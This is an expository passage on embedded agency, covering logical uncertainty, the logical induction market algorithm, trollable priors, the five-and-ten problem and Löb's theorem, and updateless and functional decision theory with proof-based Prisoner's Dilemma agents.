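Soares based his call for a theory of logical uncertainty on an argument about size. Solomonoff's predictor can handle an unknown world because it is larger than that world. It runs every program, and by assumption one of them is the world. A reasoner inside the world cannot be larger than the world, and if it considers only small, fast programs, it rules out its own existence. For example, running every program shorter than 20 bits for up to 1,000 steps can take a billion steps per observation, but no hypothesis takes more than 1,000. Raising the limit to 10,000 steps per program doesn't help, because the reasoner itself then needs ten billion.

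The argument applies to any reasoner that has to run a hypothesis to find out what it predicts. Writing a hypothesis down takes far less computation than running it. The laws of physics might fit on a few pages, even though nothing inside the universe could use them to simulate the whole universe. So a reasoner could keep hypotheses that it cannot run, but to update them on evidence it would need probabilities for claims such as "this program prints a 1 at step 10<sup>15</sup>". These claims are mathematical, so uncertainty about mathematics becomes part of the problem of priors.

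I think someone could build an embedded reasoner without a theory of logical uncertainty, because real reasoners get by with rough models that are small enough to run. A weather forecaster, for example, does not track every molecule. But the builder would have trouble explaining why the reasoner worked. A set of hypotheses that contains only rough models leaves out the true one, so guarantees that assume a "grain of truth" no longer apply. How far to trust a rough model also depends on how closely it follows exact laws that the reasoner cannot run, so the reasoner is again uncertain about the result of a computation it has not finished.

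### Earlier attempts

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer whose program we know. We might be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss we did not see, or because the program checks whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even and we have not calculated that digit.

Ordinary probability theory can represent only the first kind of uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because a provable statement follows from anything. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The British statistician I. J. Good had noticed this problem by 1950.

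In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman described coherent probabilities over the sentences of a formal language, which represent the beliefs of a reasoner with unlimited time to think. He also proposed that a reasoner's confidence in a claim of the form "for every x" should approach certainty as it checks more and more instances of the claim.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that such an ideal is far from anything a machine could use. They examine a later version by Gaifman and Marc Snir, in which every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. The sentences of arithmetic with probability 1 are then exactly the true ones. If a formula of arithmetic could define the prior, arithmetic could define its own truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. So no arithmetical formula can define the prior, which is a stronger result than its being uncomputable.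 The paper then considers a weaker framework based on provability instead of truth. Some priors in it do have arithmetical definitions, but they are still not computable.

Gaifman returned to the subject in 2004 and sketched a weaker requirement, that a reasoner's probabilities be coherent only over the limited set of sentences it is working with. This requirement leaves open which probabilities the reasoner should hold and how it should improve them.

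In 2012 Abram Demski proposed a prior over whole theories that builds each theory by drawing sentences at random, with simpler ones more likely, and discarding any that contradict earlier draws. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Demski with a computable procedure whose beliefs become coherent in the limit. But coherence in the limit is easy to achieve for provable sentences. A reasoner could give every sentence probability 0, list proofs one by one, and move each theorem to 1 when it found the proof, without ever assigning a sensible probability to an open question. Demski's prior does not guarantee reasonable beliefs before a proof is found.

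In 2013, Marcus Hutter and three colleagues defined a probability distribution that meets Gaifman's condition about universal claims and does not rule out any consistent statement. Will Sawin and Demski showed the same year that no algorithm can even approximate it. In 2015, Soares and Benja Fallenstein surveyed the questions but did not offer a theory that settled them.

### A market in sentences

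Garrabrant and colleagues start from the Dutch book, an old argument for the laws of probability. If your betting odds break those laws, a bookmaker can offer you a set of bets that loses you money whatever happens. But the bookmaker only has to know one theorem that you don't, so to be safe you would need to know all of mathematics. They therefore ask for protection only against bookmakers whose computing time is also limited.

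The reasoner's beliefs are prices. On day $n$ it publishes a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$ between 0 and 1 for each sentence $\phi$, and it must buy and sell at that price. A share in $\phi$ is worth 1 dollar if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means the reasoner gives $\phi$ a probability of 75%.

A deductive process supplies the facts. It is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences $D_1 \subseteq D_2 \subseteq \ldots$. For example, $D_n$ could contain all the theorems of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) with proofs of at most $n$ characters. On day $n$, an assignment of true and false to all sentences counts as plausible if it makes every sentence in $D_n$ true and follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

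A trader is a program that outputs a trading strategy on each day $n$, in time polynomial in $n$. The strategy turns the history of prices, including today's, into a list of orders. The orders must vary continuously with the prices, so a trader cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling when a price reaches 50 cents.

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the deductive process lists the sentence, every share is worth a dollar in all plausible worlds, and the trader gains 50 cents a day forever after risking a limited sum. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "$\phi$ or $\psi$" is provable but neither $\phi$ nor $\psi$ is. Ten shares of $\phi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents cost 5 dollars, and once the deductive process lists the disjunction, the shares are together worth at least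 10 dollars in every plausible world.

In general, let $T_i$ be the trader's orders on day $i$, counting both shares and cash, and let $\mathbb{W}(\cdot)$ be the value of a portfolio in the world $\mathbb{W}$. The trader exploits the market if the set

$$\Big\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i(\mathbb{P})\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ plausible on day } n \Big\}$$

is bounded below but not above. The lower bound excludes a gambler who doubles the stake after every loss. The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market, and any market that meets it is a logical inductor. A shorter version of the work, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), presents the criterion as a partial solution.

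### How the algorithm sets its prices

The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. The proof gives an algorithm with three parts.

The first part gives a trader a budget of $b$ dollars. It scales down any order that could take the trader's losses past $b$ in some plausible world, and it stops the trader permanently once the losses have reached $b$ in at least one such world. A trader that has won money can bet more.

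The second part combines all the polynomial-time traders into a single firm. A computer can list them by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and cutting the program off when its time runs out. The $k$-th trader on the list joins on day $k$. Nobody knows in advance how much a good trader needs to risk, so the firm includes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget $b$ and multiplies that copy's orders by $2^{-k-b}$. The most the firm can ever lose is

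$$\sum_{k \ge 1}\sum_{b \ge 1} 2^{-k-b}\, b = 2 \text{ dollars.}$$

If any trader makes unlimited profits, the firm receives a fixed fraction of them and loses at most 2 dollars on all the others combined, so the firm's profits are unlimited too.

The third part looks at the firm's strategy for the day and finds prices at which the firm has nothing to gain. Take any list of prices $V$ for the sentences that the firm might trade. Raise the price of each sentence by the number of shares the firm would buy at $V$, lower it by the number it would sell, and keep the result between 0 and 1:

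$$\text{new price of } \phi = \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ V(\phi) + T(V)[\phi])\big)$$

where $T(V)[\phi]$ is the number of shares of $\phi$ in the firm's order. Since orders are continuous, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that some list of prices is left unchanged by this adjustment. At those prices the firm buys a sentence only if it already costs a dollar and sells only if it costs nothing, and neither trade can make money in any world. An exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers. The algorithm therefore searches through lists of fractions until it finds one that limits the firm's gain on day $n$ to $2^{-n}$ dollars.

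The firm can then never gain more than a dollar in total. If any trader exploited the market, the firm would gain without limit, so no trader exploits it.

Suppose the firm had only two traders and traded only one sentence, at price $p$. The first trader orders $0.9 - p$ shares at a weight of 1/4, and the second orders $0.3 - p$ shares at a weight of 1/8, where a negative order is a sale. Their weighted orders cancel at $p = 0.7$. Because the first trader has twice the weight, the price is half as far from 0.9 as from 0.3. The weights play the role of $2^{-\ell}$ in Solomonoff's prior, and the order in which the designer lists the traders matters much like the choice of universal machine.

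### A distant digit of π

For n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the claim "digit number $\mathrm{Ack}(n,n)$ of π is a 7" is easy to write down and can in principle be proved or refuted. But the Ackermann function $\mathrm{Ack}$ grows so fast that these digits soon become impossible to calculate in practice.

Suppose the market kept pricing new claims of this kind at 7 cents. A trader could buy one share, wait until the deductive process settled the claim, and then buy a share in the next. If one claim in ten is true, 1,000 shares cost 70 dollars and pay about 100, and the profit grows without limit as the trader repeats this. If the market charged 12 cents, a trader could sell instead. Since no trader exploits a logical inductor, the price of the $n$-th claim on day $n$ must approach 10 cents. Once the deductive process works out a particular digit, the price of the claim about it goes to a dollar or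 to zero.

The theorem applies only if no efficient strategy, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a subsequence of claims that are true more often or less often than one time in ten. Mathematicians have not proved this about π. If an efficient way to predict the digits existed, some trader would use it, and the prices would reflect it.

The market's prices also come to reflect patterns where they exist. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input. No general proof of this exists, but one can prove it for any single input by running the program. They show that the day-$n$ price of "the output on input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2" approaches a dollar as $n$ grows, however long the program would take to run on those inputs, and that the prices of the three separate outputs approach a total of one dollar. They compare the market to G. H. Hardy,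 who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones. The theory is attractive for an embedded reasoner because it yields justified opinions about programs that the reasoner has no time to run.

### What the theorems imply for priors

Every price in a logical inductor converges, because otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ form a coherent probability distribution over the consistent completions of the axioms. They are the beliefs of a reasoner that has thought forever and seen no data, and are the closest thing in the theory to a traditional prior.

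This limit never becomes certain without a proof. Suppose the price of $\phi$ fell toward zero although the axioms do not refute $\phi$. A trader with 1 dollar could spend 50 cents on a share when the price dropped below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it dropped below 25, and so on. It would spend at most a dollar and end up with an unlimited number of shares. Some plausible world always makes $\phi$ true, so the trader's possible winnings would have no upper bound, and it would exploit the market. A sharper version of the result ties the floor to simplicity:

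$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi) \;\geq\; C \cdot 2^{-\kappa(\phi)}$$

where $\kappa(\phi)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $\phi$, and $C$ is a fixed positive constant. An infinite list of axioms also keeps positive probability as a whole, provided that it is consistent and a program can list it. If the limit treated each axiom of set theory as an independent coin toss, the probability that they all hold would be zero.

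The most important of these theorems for the problem of priors is about ordinary data. Add symbols $b_1, b_2, \ldots$ to the language, about which the axioms imply nothing, and read $b_i$ as "the $i$-th observation is a 1". Any string of observations $x$ now corresponds to a sentence. Garrabrant and his co-authors prove that there is a positive constant $C$ with

$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(x) \;>\; C \cdot M(x) \quad \text{for every string } x$$

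where $M$ is Solomonoff's prior. Since $M$ dominates every computable forecaster, $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ does too. The system that estimates digits of π is therefore also, in the limit, a universal predictor of coin tosses and planetary positions.

The reverse inequality fails for every constant. $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ gives positive probability to the set of all complete extensions of Peano arithmetic, and $M$ cannot, because a computer can approximate $M$ from below. If $M$ gave that set positive probability, random sampling could produce a complete extension with positive probability, which is known to be impossible. For the same reason, feeding Solomonoff's predictor a growing list of axioms would not work as a way to get probabilities for arithmetical statements. The probability of the axioms seen so far would shrink toward zero, and the conditional probabilities could behave badly.

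But dominance holds only in the limit, which no reasoner reaches. Each day's prices are computable, so Putnam's diagonal argument applies to any prior made by freezing the prices on a particular day. Solomonoff's prior is also the limit of a computable process, so the real advance over it is in the results about prices on day $n$, such as the one about π. Those results concern claims that a program can list. The basic framework also requires the deductive process to be computable. Garrabrant and his colleagues mention that one can build a version that receives a random bit every day, but they do not develop it.

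The theory also does not satisfy Gaifman's condition, and no theory with computable approximations and a coherent limit can. A logical inductor for Peano arithmetic comes to expect that there is no proof of a contradiction within any length given by a computable function. But its confidence in the general claim "Peano arithmetic is consistent" stays below 1, because the axioms cannot prove it.

### Beliefs about itself

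AIXI's own behaviour lies outside the set of environments it can consider. A logical inductor is a computable process, so arithmetic can describe it, and it learns to assign accurate probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. If its probability for the $n$-th sentence in some easily generated list is above 70% on day $n$, then its probability for "today's probability for that sentence is above 70%" approaches 100% as $n$ grows, with a small allowance for cases close to 70%.

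Sentences that refer to their own prices need not cause paradoxes. Let $\chi_n$ be the sentence "on day $n$ the price of this sentence is below 80 cents". If the price is below 80 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy it. If the price is 80 cents or more, the sentence is false and they should sell. Because the continuity rule requires every trader to pass smoothly from buying to selling, there is a price at which the firm does neither, and that price tends to 80 cents. It comes so close that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. Garrabrant and his colleagues compare this to a friend with a brain scanner who asks how confident you are that your confidence in this very claim will be below 80% at ten tomorrow morning.

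A logical inductor also comes to trust its later beliefs. Its price today approaches its own expectation of its price on a given later day, so it never predicts a rise that it has not already taken into account. Very roughly, for a later day and a probability $p$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\big(\phi \mid \mathbb{P}_{\text{later}}(\phi) > p\big) \;\gtrsim\; p$$

If a logical inductor learned that tomorrow it would be more than 95% sure of something, it would be about that sure today. The exact theorem replaces the sharp threshold with a blurred one, so that the inductor can still distrust its future self about sentences like $\chi_n$. These results come closest to what an embedded reasoner needs, because a world that contains the reasoner also contains its later thoughts.

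### Whether a fixed prior could do the same

Logical inductors set their prices on day $n$ by a fixed-point search rather than by updating a prior, so these prices need not equal the previous day's prices conditioned on the new theorems. A more traditional approach would fix a computable prior over sentences, coherent with respect to "and", "or" and "not", and condition it on each theorem once it is proved. Such a prior would be particularly useful for updateless decision theory, which uses its prior to choose policies.

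Demski found that this approach fails badly. For any unsettled sentence $X$, there is always a theorem $Y$ that the reasoner has not yet seen and whose probability conditional on $X$ is at most about 1/2. (Otherwise an algorithm could use the prior to separate provable sentences from refutable ones, which is impossible.) Because $Y$ is a theorem, so is "$X$ implies $Y$", and conditioning on that statement at least roughly halves the odds of $X$. Repeating this lowers the probability of $X$ from 1/2 to about 1/3, then 1/5, then 1/9. Theorems of the form "not-$X$ implies $Y$" push it back up. Someone who chooses which proofs to present can therefore swing the reasoner's belief up and down forever without lying, and Demski called such a reasoner trollable.

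The mathematician Sam Eisenstat found a prior that avoids this, and Demski published it in 2018. Eisenstat's model draws sentences one at a time from a fixed distribution $\mu$, which gives every sentence a positive probability, and keeps each one unless it contradicts those already kept by the rules of propositional logic. On seeing a theorem, the reasoner conditions on that sentence being the next one kept. Whenever the sentences kept so far leave $X$ open, the next one kept is $X$ with probability at least $\mu(X)$ and not-$X$ with probability at least $\mu(\text{not-}X)$. The probability of $X$ therefore stays between $\mu(X)$ and $1 - \mu(\text{not-}X)$ until the evidence settles it. Eisenstat also showed that the beliefs converge to a coherent distribution.

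Eisenstat's construction is a proper prior with proper updating. Unlike the trollable reasoner, a reasoner using it treats a proof as an event that happened and takes into account how it came to see that proof. The construction does not come with logical induction's theorems about learning patterns before the proofs arrive. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents logical induction as one way for an agent to assign probabilities to statements it has neither proved nor refuted.

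### How well logical induction fits an embedded reasoner

The theory's best feature for an embedded reasoner is that its experts, the traders, can be small. Each of Solomonoff's programs has to predict everything the reasoner sees, whereas a trader can use just one fact about how two prices should be related. For example, it can profit by buying both $\phi$ and not-$\phi$ when their prices add up to less than a dollar, whatever $\phi$ means. Many such traders together can shape beliefs about a world that none of them could simulate.

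This partly answers the argument from size. The algorithm runs more traders each day, with looser time limits, so the algorithm and any world that contains it eventually take longer to run than any single trader. But a trader can bet on a sentence about that world without running it. The limiting price of a sentence that the axioms do not refute is never zero, so a logical inductor need not become certain that it does not exist.

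The guarantees, however, constrain prices on any particular day very little. One could set every price on day 23 to zero and still have a logical inductor, because changes on finitely many days don't affect whether the criterion is met. Solomonoff's bound limits the total error in terms of the length of a program, but no computable limit is possible here. Suppose a computable function gave, for every theorem and every level below a dollar, a day after which the theorem's price would stay above that level. One could then test any sentence by searching for a proof while checking whether its price was too low after a stated day. Either a proof or a low price would eventually turn up, because the price of an unprovable sentence eventually stays below some level under a dollar. This would decide which sentences are provable, which no algorithm can do.

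The algorithm is also extremely slow. To keep traders within budget, the algorithm as written checks every plausible combination of truth values for the sentences they trade. With 300 logically unrelated sentences there are 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the algorithm has an "abysmal runtime" and intend it as a theoretical model, as Solomonoff's was. That defence is reasonable for a definition of good reasoning, but weaker for a reasoner that must fit inside its world, because the original complaint about Solomonoff's predictor was that it did not fit.

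Logical induction also does not locate the reasoner in a physical world. A logical inductor can reason about itself as a program, but the framework does not specify which physical object runs that program. Theorems and data reach the market through a channel that no event in the world can damage, and in this respect the framework resembles AIXI.

Bensinger's and Soares's test cases show what logical induction leaves unsolved. A sentence can describe both the laws of Cai's grid and a bridge to Cai's colours, so a logical inductor can assign probabilities to both of Cai's hypotheses. But the simplicity bound sets only a minimum probability for each hypothesis and does not fix the ratio between them. On the anvil problem, suppose the inductor receives daily reports on whether its machine is still running. A trader that sells "the machine stops tomorrow" wins every bet that is ever settled, so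 the inductor's probability for that claim falls toward zero however dangerous the world is. This is the same false confidence that Martin and colleagues found in AIXI.

In the Heating Up game, the amount of computing matters, but a logical inductor does not control how much it does. It runs its traders on a fixed schedule and does not choose which questions to work on. An agent built around it could assign an accurate probability to "I will overheat if I try to reverse the hash", but to use that probability, it would still need to work out what would happen if it did something else.

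## The case for starting with logical counterfactuals

To choose well in the Heating Up game, an agent needs to forecast the outcomes of both the action it will take and the one it won't. AIXI gets both forecasts by running its environment programs with each action as input. An embedded agent has no such input to vary, so it needs some other account of what makes a forecast about an untaken action right or wrong.

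The main argument for working on logical counterfactuals before the prior comes from an example in which an agent has the full source code of itself and its world, and plenty of time to think. The agent still makes the wrong choice, and a better prior could not help it because it has nothing left to be uncertain about.

### Five dollars or ten

The agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant write the world as a program U, which returns 10 if the agent program A returns 10, and 5 if A returns 5. The agent works as follows:

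1. Spend some time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if A returns 5 then U returns *x*, and if A returns 10 then U returns *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, return 5.
3. Otherwise, return 10.

Each program can refer to its own code and the other's by a standard trick called quining. If the search is long enough, the agent always returns 5, even though one would expect it to find no proof that five beats ten and so to reach line 3.

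The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If arithmetic can prove $\Box P \to P$, where $\Box P$ means "there is a proof of $P$", then it can also prove $P$. Now let $P$ be the sentence "if A returns 5 then U returns 5, and if A returns 10 then U returns 0".

Suppose there is a proof of $P$. The search finds it, with *x* = 5 and *y* = 0, and line 2 makes the agent return 5. The world then returns 5, so the first half of $P$ is true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not return 10, and an "if-then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. So if $P$ has a proof, $P$ is true. Arithmetic can prove this implication because it follows from the code of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can then prove $P$ itself, and the agent finds that proof and takes the five dollars.

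The agent has made no logical error, because "If I take the ten, I get nothing" is true of an agent that never takes the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, and they stress that further thought does not correct it, because the proof causes the agent to behave in the way that makes its conclusion true.

### Repairs and what they cost

One repair is to search through short proofs first and act on the first full comparison found. This works here because U is so simple that the genuine proof is very short. But if U is replaced with a complicated program that provably does the same thing, the genuine proof gets longer, while the spurious one hardly grows because it doesn't have to trace U's computation.

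Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, order the search by outcome instead. Their agent starts with the best outcome and works down, looking for a proof that some action leads to each one, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof. In the five-and-ten problem, it first looks for a proof that taking the five leads to 10 dollars. If there were one, the agent would take the five and get 5 dollars, and arithmetic would contradict itself, so there is no such proof. The agent then easily proves that taking the ten leads to 10 dollars, and takes the ten. It acts before it would look for a spurious proof that the ten is worth nothing. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed in 2014 that an agent of this kind reliably gets the best outcome for which a proof exists.

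However, the agent has to know when no proof exists, which would require an oracle for the halting problem, and the approach doesn't work where outcomes are uncertain.

Another repair is the chicken rule: if an agent proves it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action. If arithmetic is consistent, the agent can then never prove what it will do, which blocks the usual spurious proofs. But the rule also means the agent could take an action only because it had proved it would not, which is a bad reason to act.

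An agent that is uncertain of its own behaviour because its hardware might fail can still get its counterfactuals wrong. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Conditional on going right, it is malfunctioning and should expect trouble, so it goes left. Its conditional probabilities are well defined, but they describe what happens when it malfunctions rather than what would happen if it chose to go right.

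A designer could instead force the agent to try every action occasionally, at times it cannot predict, so that its expectations rest on experience. This is called epsilon-exploration, after the small probability ε of a forced action. Sooner or later, a forced action will be disastrous. The agent also learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read his source code. He might profit from a single random theft, because the interviewer could not have foreseen it, but he would not get the job if he had a policy of stealing.

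### Causal and evidential choice

Decision theorists have two standard ways of evaluating an action. In evidential decision theory, the agent treats the action as a piece of news and asks how good the world would probably be if the news were true:

$$V(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,u(o)$$

where $o$ ranges over outcomes and $u$ is their utility. In causal decision theory, the agent counts only what the action brings about. The philosopher James Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes this as

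$$U(a) = \sum_{K} P(K)\,u(a, K)$$

Each $K$ is a dependency hypothesis, a full specification of how the things the agent cares about might depend on what it does. The weights $P(K)$ stay the same whichever action the agent considers.

Soares and Fallenstein compare an evidential agent and a causal agent on a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical deterministic programs. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The evidential agent reasons that its twin will do whatever it does, so it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. It therefore cooperates, provided that it does not already know its own action. The causal agent gives its twin some fixed probability $p$ of cooperating. Cooperation is then worth $2p$ and defection $2p + 1$, so it defects, its twin does the same, and each gets 1.

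Evidential choice looks better here, but it does badly in Soares and Fallenstein's blackmail case. A trading program assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the program perfectly, finds out whether the scandal is real. He demands $100 million only if there is no scandal and the program would pay, or there is a scandal and it would refuse. His message explains these conditions. An evidential agent that receives it pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. But paying has no effect on whether there is one. Averaged over both possibilities, an agent that would pay loses $100.2 million and one that would refuse loses $0.6 million.

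Neither theory correctly identifies which facts depend on the agent's decision. When the agent considers defecting, its twin's action should vary with its own, because the same program produces both. When it considers paying, the researcher's prediction should vary with its choice, but the scandal should not. To evaluate defecting, the agent must suppose that its decision program, given this input, returns "defect". If the program in fact returns "cooperate", that supposition is logically false, like a mistake in arithmetic, and the agent needs a logical counterfactual to determine which other facts would change with it.

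### Updateless and functional decision theory

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) starts from an agent that knows its own source code $S$ and has a string $X$ containing all its memories and sensory data. It must choose an output string $Y$. The agent cares about a list of programs $P_1, P_2, \ldots$ that might describe the universe, some of which contain $S$. Its choice is

$$Y^* = \arg\max_{Y} \sum_{E_1, E_2, \ldots} P_Y(E_1, E_2, \ldots)\; U(E_1, E_2, \ldots)$$

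where $E_i$ is a possible history of how program $P_i$ runs, $U$ is the utility of all those histories together, and $P_Y$ gives their probabilities on the supposition that $S$ returns $Y$ when its input is $X$. This is the original form of updateless decision theory, or UDT. The agent never discards possible worlds because of what it has seen. If a program never runs $S$ on input $X$ and does not otherwise depend on the output, the choice makes no difference there and the agent can ignore it.

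Dai's main example is counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that updates on seeing heads keeps its money. A UDT agent pays, because with a starting balance of $100 and an accurate predictor, a policy of paying gives an average balance of $5,050, compared with $100 for a policy of refusing.

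UDT also reproduces ordinary Bayesian learning when that is the best policy. For example, an agent might predict draws from an urn of five red and five white balls, aiming for the best average score over all possible orders. Its best policy is to use the fraction of remaining balls that are red as its probability that the next ball is red, which matches Bayes' rule.

In the original version, the agent chooses an output for one input at a time. Dai later changed the theory so that the agent chooses a whole mapping from inputs to outputs, and McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula

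$$EU(f) = \sum_{E} M(f, E)\,U(E)$$

Here $f$ is a mapping, $E$ is a complete history of the programs, and $M(f,E)$ is the probability of that history if the agent implements $f$. The agent finds the best mapping before it looks at its input, then returns the output that mapping gives for that input.

All the difficulty is in $P_Y$ and $M$. Dai assigns them to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which somehow forms beliefs about the consequences of each output, and he lists how to handle mathematical uncertainty as an open problem. But a theory of logical uncertainty would only give the agent the probability that $S$ returns $Y$. The formula also requires probabilities for the consequences of outputs that $S$ never returns.

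Functional decision theory, or FDT, uses a similar idea in the language of causal models. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that an agent treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function, and ask which output of that function would have the best results. With $x$ for the decision problem, this comes to

$$\mathrm{FDT}(x) = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,U \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(x) = a)\,\big]$$

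The symbol "do", from Judea Pearl's work on causation, means setting a variable directly and working out the effects. A causal agent sets its physical action, while an FDT agent sets the output of its decision function. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) explains that the FDT agent then updates every variable that logically depends on that output, including the choices of agents with correlated decision procedures. Levinstein and Soares defend FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020), where they describe it as a generalization of UDT and acknowledge that it faces conceptual problems of its own.

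Many philosophers reject FDT's verdicts. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz considers a predictor that puts $1,000 in one transparent box and puts $1 million in another only if it expects you to leave the $1,000. He argues that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though people who take only one box nearly always end up richer. In his view, the success of a type of agent does not show that its choice was rational. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes a compromise that keeps FDT's recommendations but explains them as something like cooperating with one's past self.

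This disagreement matters less for the design of embedded agents than one might expect. Everyone agrees that the ten-dollar bill is better than the five, so people who disagree about the transparent boxes can still agree that the proof-searching agent is wrong to take the five.

### Why the agent cannot be left to fix it

Soares and Fallenstein argue that a capable agent with a bad theory of counterfactuals may not replace it with a good one, because it would use the bad theory to judge the replacement. Consider an agent that chooses actions only by their causal effects. If it knows that someone will soon copy it and make it play a game against the copy, it will rewrite itself to cooperate, because this causes the copy to cooperate too. If it can rewrite itself only just after the copying, it declines, because its decision no longer has a causal effect on the copy.

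A researcher who has stolen the agent's original code could exploit this. Suppose he can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The agent can still rewrite itself to refuse, and the researcher could work out from the old code that it would do so. Yet a causal agent sees no benefit in the change, because rewriting itself cannot affect the stolen copy. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that, under some causal models of the problem, it would even pay $49 million to avoid the change. Since the agent would not correct this flaw itself, its designers need to get at least this part of its decision-making right before they switch it on.

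### Cooperation by proof

Löb's theorem can also help an agent. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study programs that play the game once after reading each other's source code. An older solution, cooperating only with an exact copy of oneself, is safe but fails if the other program differs by a single character. Simulating the opponent does not work either, because two such programs would simulate each other forever.

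The paper's first program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Nobody can exploit it if its proofs are sound. When two FairBots meet, it seems just as consistent for both to defect as for both to cooperate, but Vladimir Slepnev showed that they cooperate. Let $A$ and $B$ be the claims that the first and the second FairBot cooperate. Their code guarantees that

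$$\Box A \to B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Box B \to A$$

If "$A$ and $B$" has a proof, then each claim has a proof, each program finds the one it needs, and both cooperate. So a proof of "$A$ and $B$" would make it true, and by Löb's theorem there is a proof. The same form of argument leads the other agent to take the five-dollar bill. The argument works even if the two programs are written in different programming languages or search for proofs in different formal systems.

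FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, getting 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. PrudentBot corrects this weakness. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the unconditional cooperator. The proof about DefectBot needs a slightly stronger system, arithmetic plus the assumption that arithmetic is consistent. For example, PrudentBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists in arithmetic would also prove that arithmetic is consistent, which arithmetic cannot prove about itself if it is consistent.

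Barasz and his co-authors regard provability as a genuine framework for counterfactual reasoning, but their programs avoid the hard kind of counterfactual. FairBot doesn't evaluate what would happen if it acted differently. PrudentBot checks how its opponent would act against another program, but the opponent takes a program as its input, so the result is well defined. The programs also aren't guaranteed to get the best available result, and the paper describes several obstacles to defining "best" for them.

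Being good at prediction can even be a disadvantage. In a game of Slepnev's, a person and an agent each write down a number from 0 to 10, and each gets that many dollars unless the total exceeds 10. The person knows only that the agent predicts well, and writes 9. The proof-based version of UDT predicts that the person will write 9, so it writes 1.

### When a logical inductor supplies the beliefs

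Proof-based agents need certainty, so a natural alternative was an agent that takes its conditional expectations from a logical inductor. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, shows that such an agent can also take the five dollars instead of the ten. On day $n$, the agent takes the five if the market's expected payoff is higher conditional on taking the five than conditional on taking the ten.

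In the market, a conditional bet is void if its condition fails. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and bets that the ten is worth nothing. The agent takes the five. The trader's bets about the ten are void and its bets about the five are accurate, so it keeps its money and can do the same thing the next day. No other trader is rich enough to move the price. The agent takes the five forever, even though the market is a logical inductor. Sam Eisenstat pointed out that an inductor forced to respect proofs would handle this case. Garrabrant's example matters more for problems where the agent can't find a proof and has to generalize from experience.

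Forced exploration makes the bets on the ten pay out occasionally, and the agent then learns to take the ten nearly all the time. Garrabrant changes the payoff to show what exploration misses:

$$U_n = A_n + 100 \cdot \mathbb{P}_n(A_n = 5)^{1000}$$

The agent still gets the bill it takes, but it gets up to 100 more if the market gave a probability close to 1 that it would take the five. An agent that takes the five on all but one day in 100,000 would average about 104. But the market cannot predict which days the agent will explore, so on any given day the bonus is the same whichever bill the agent takes. The agent therefore learns from exploring that the ten is worth 5 more. It ends up taking the ten almost every day and gets about 10.

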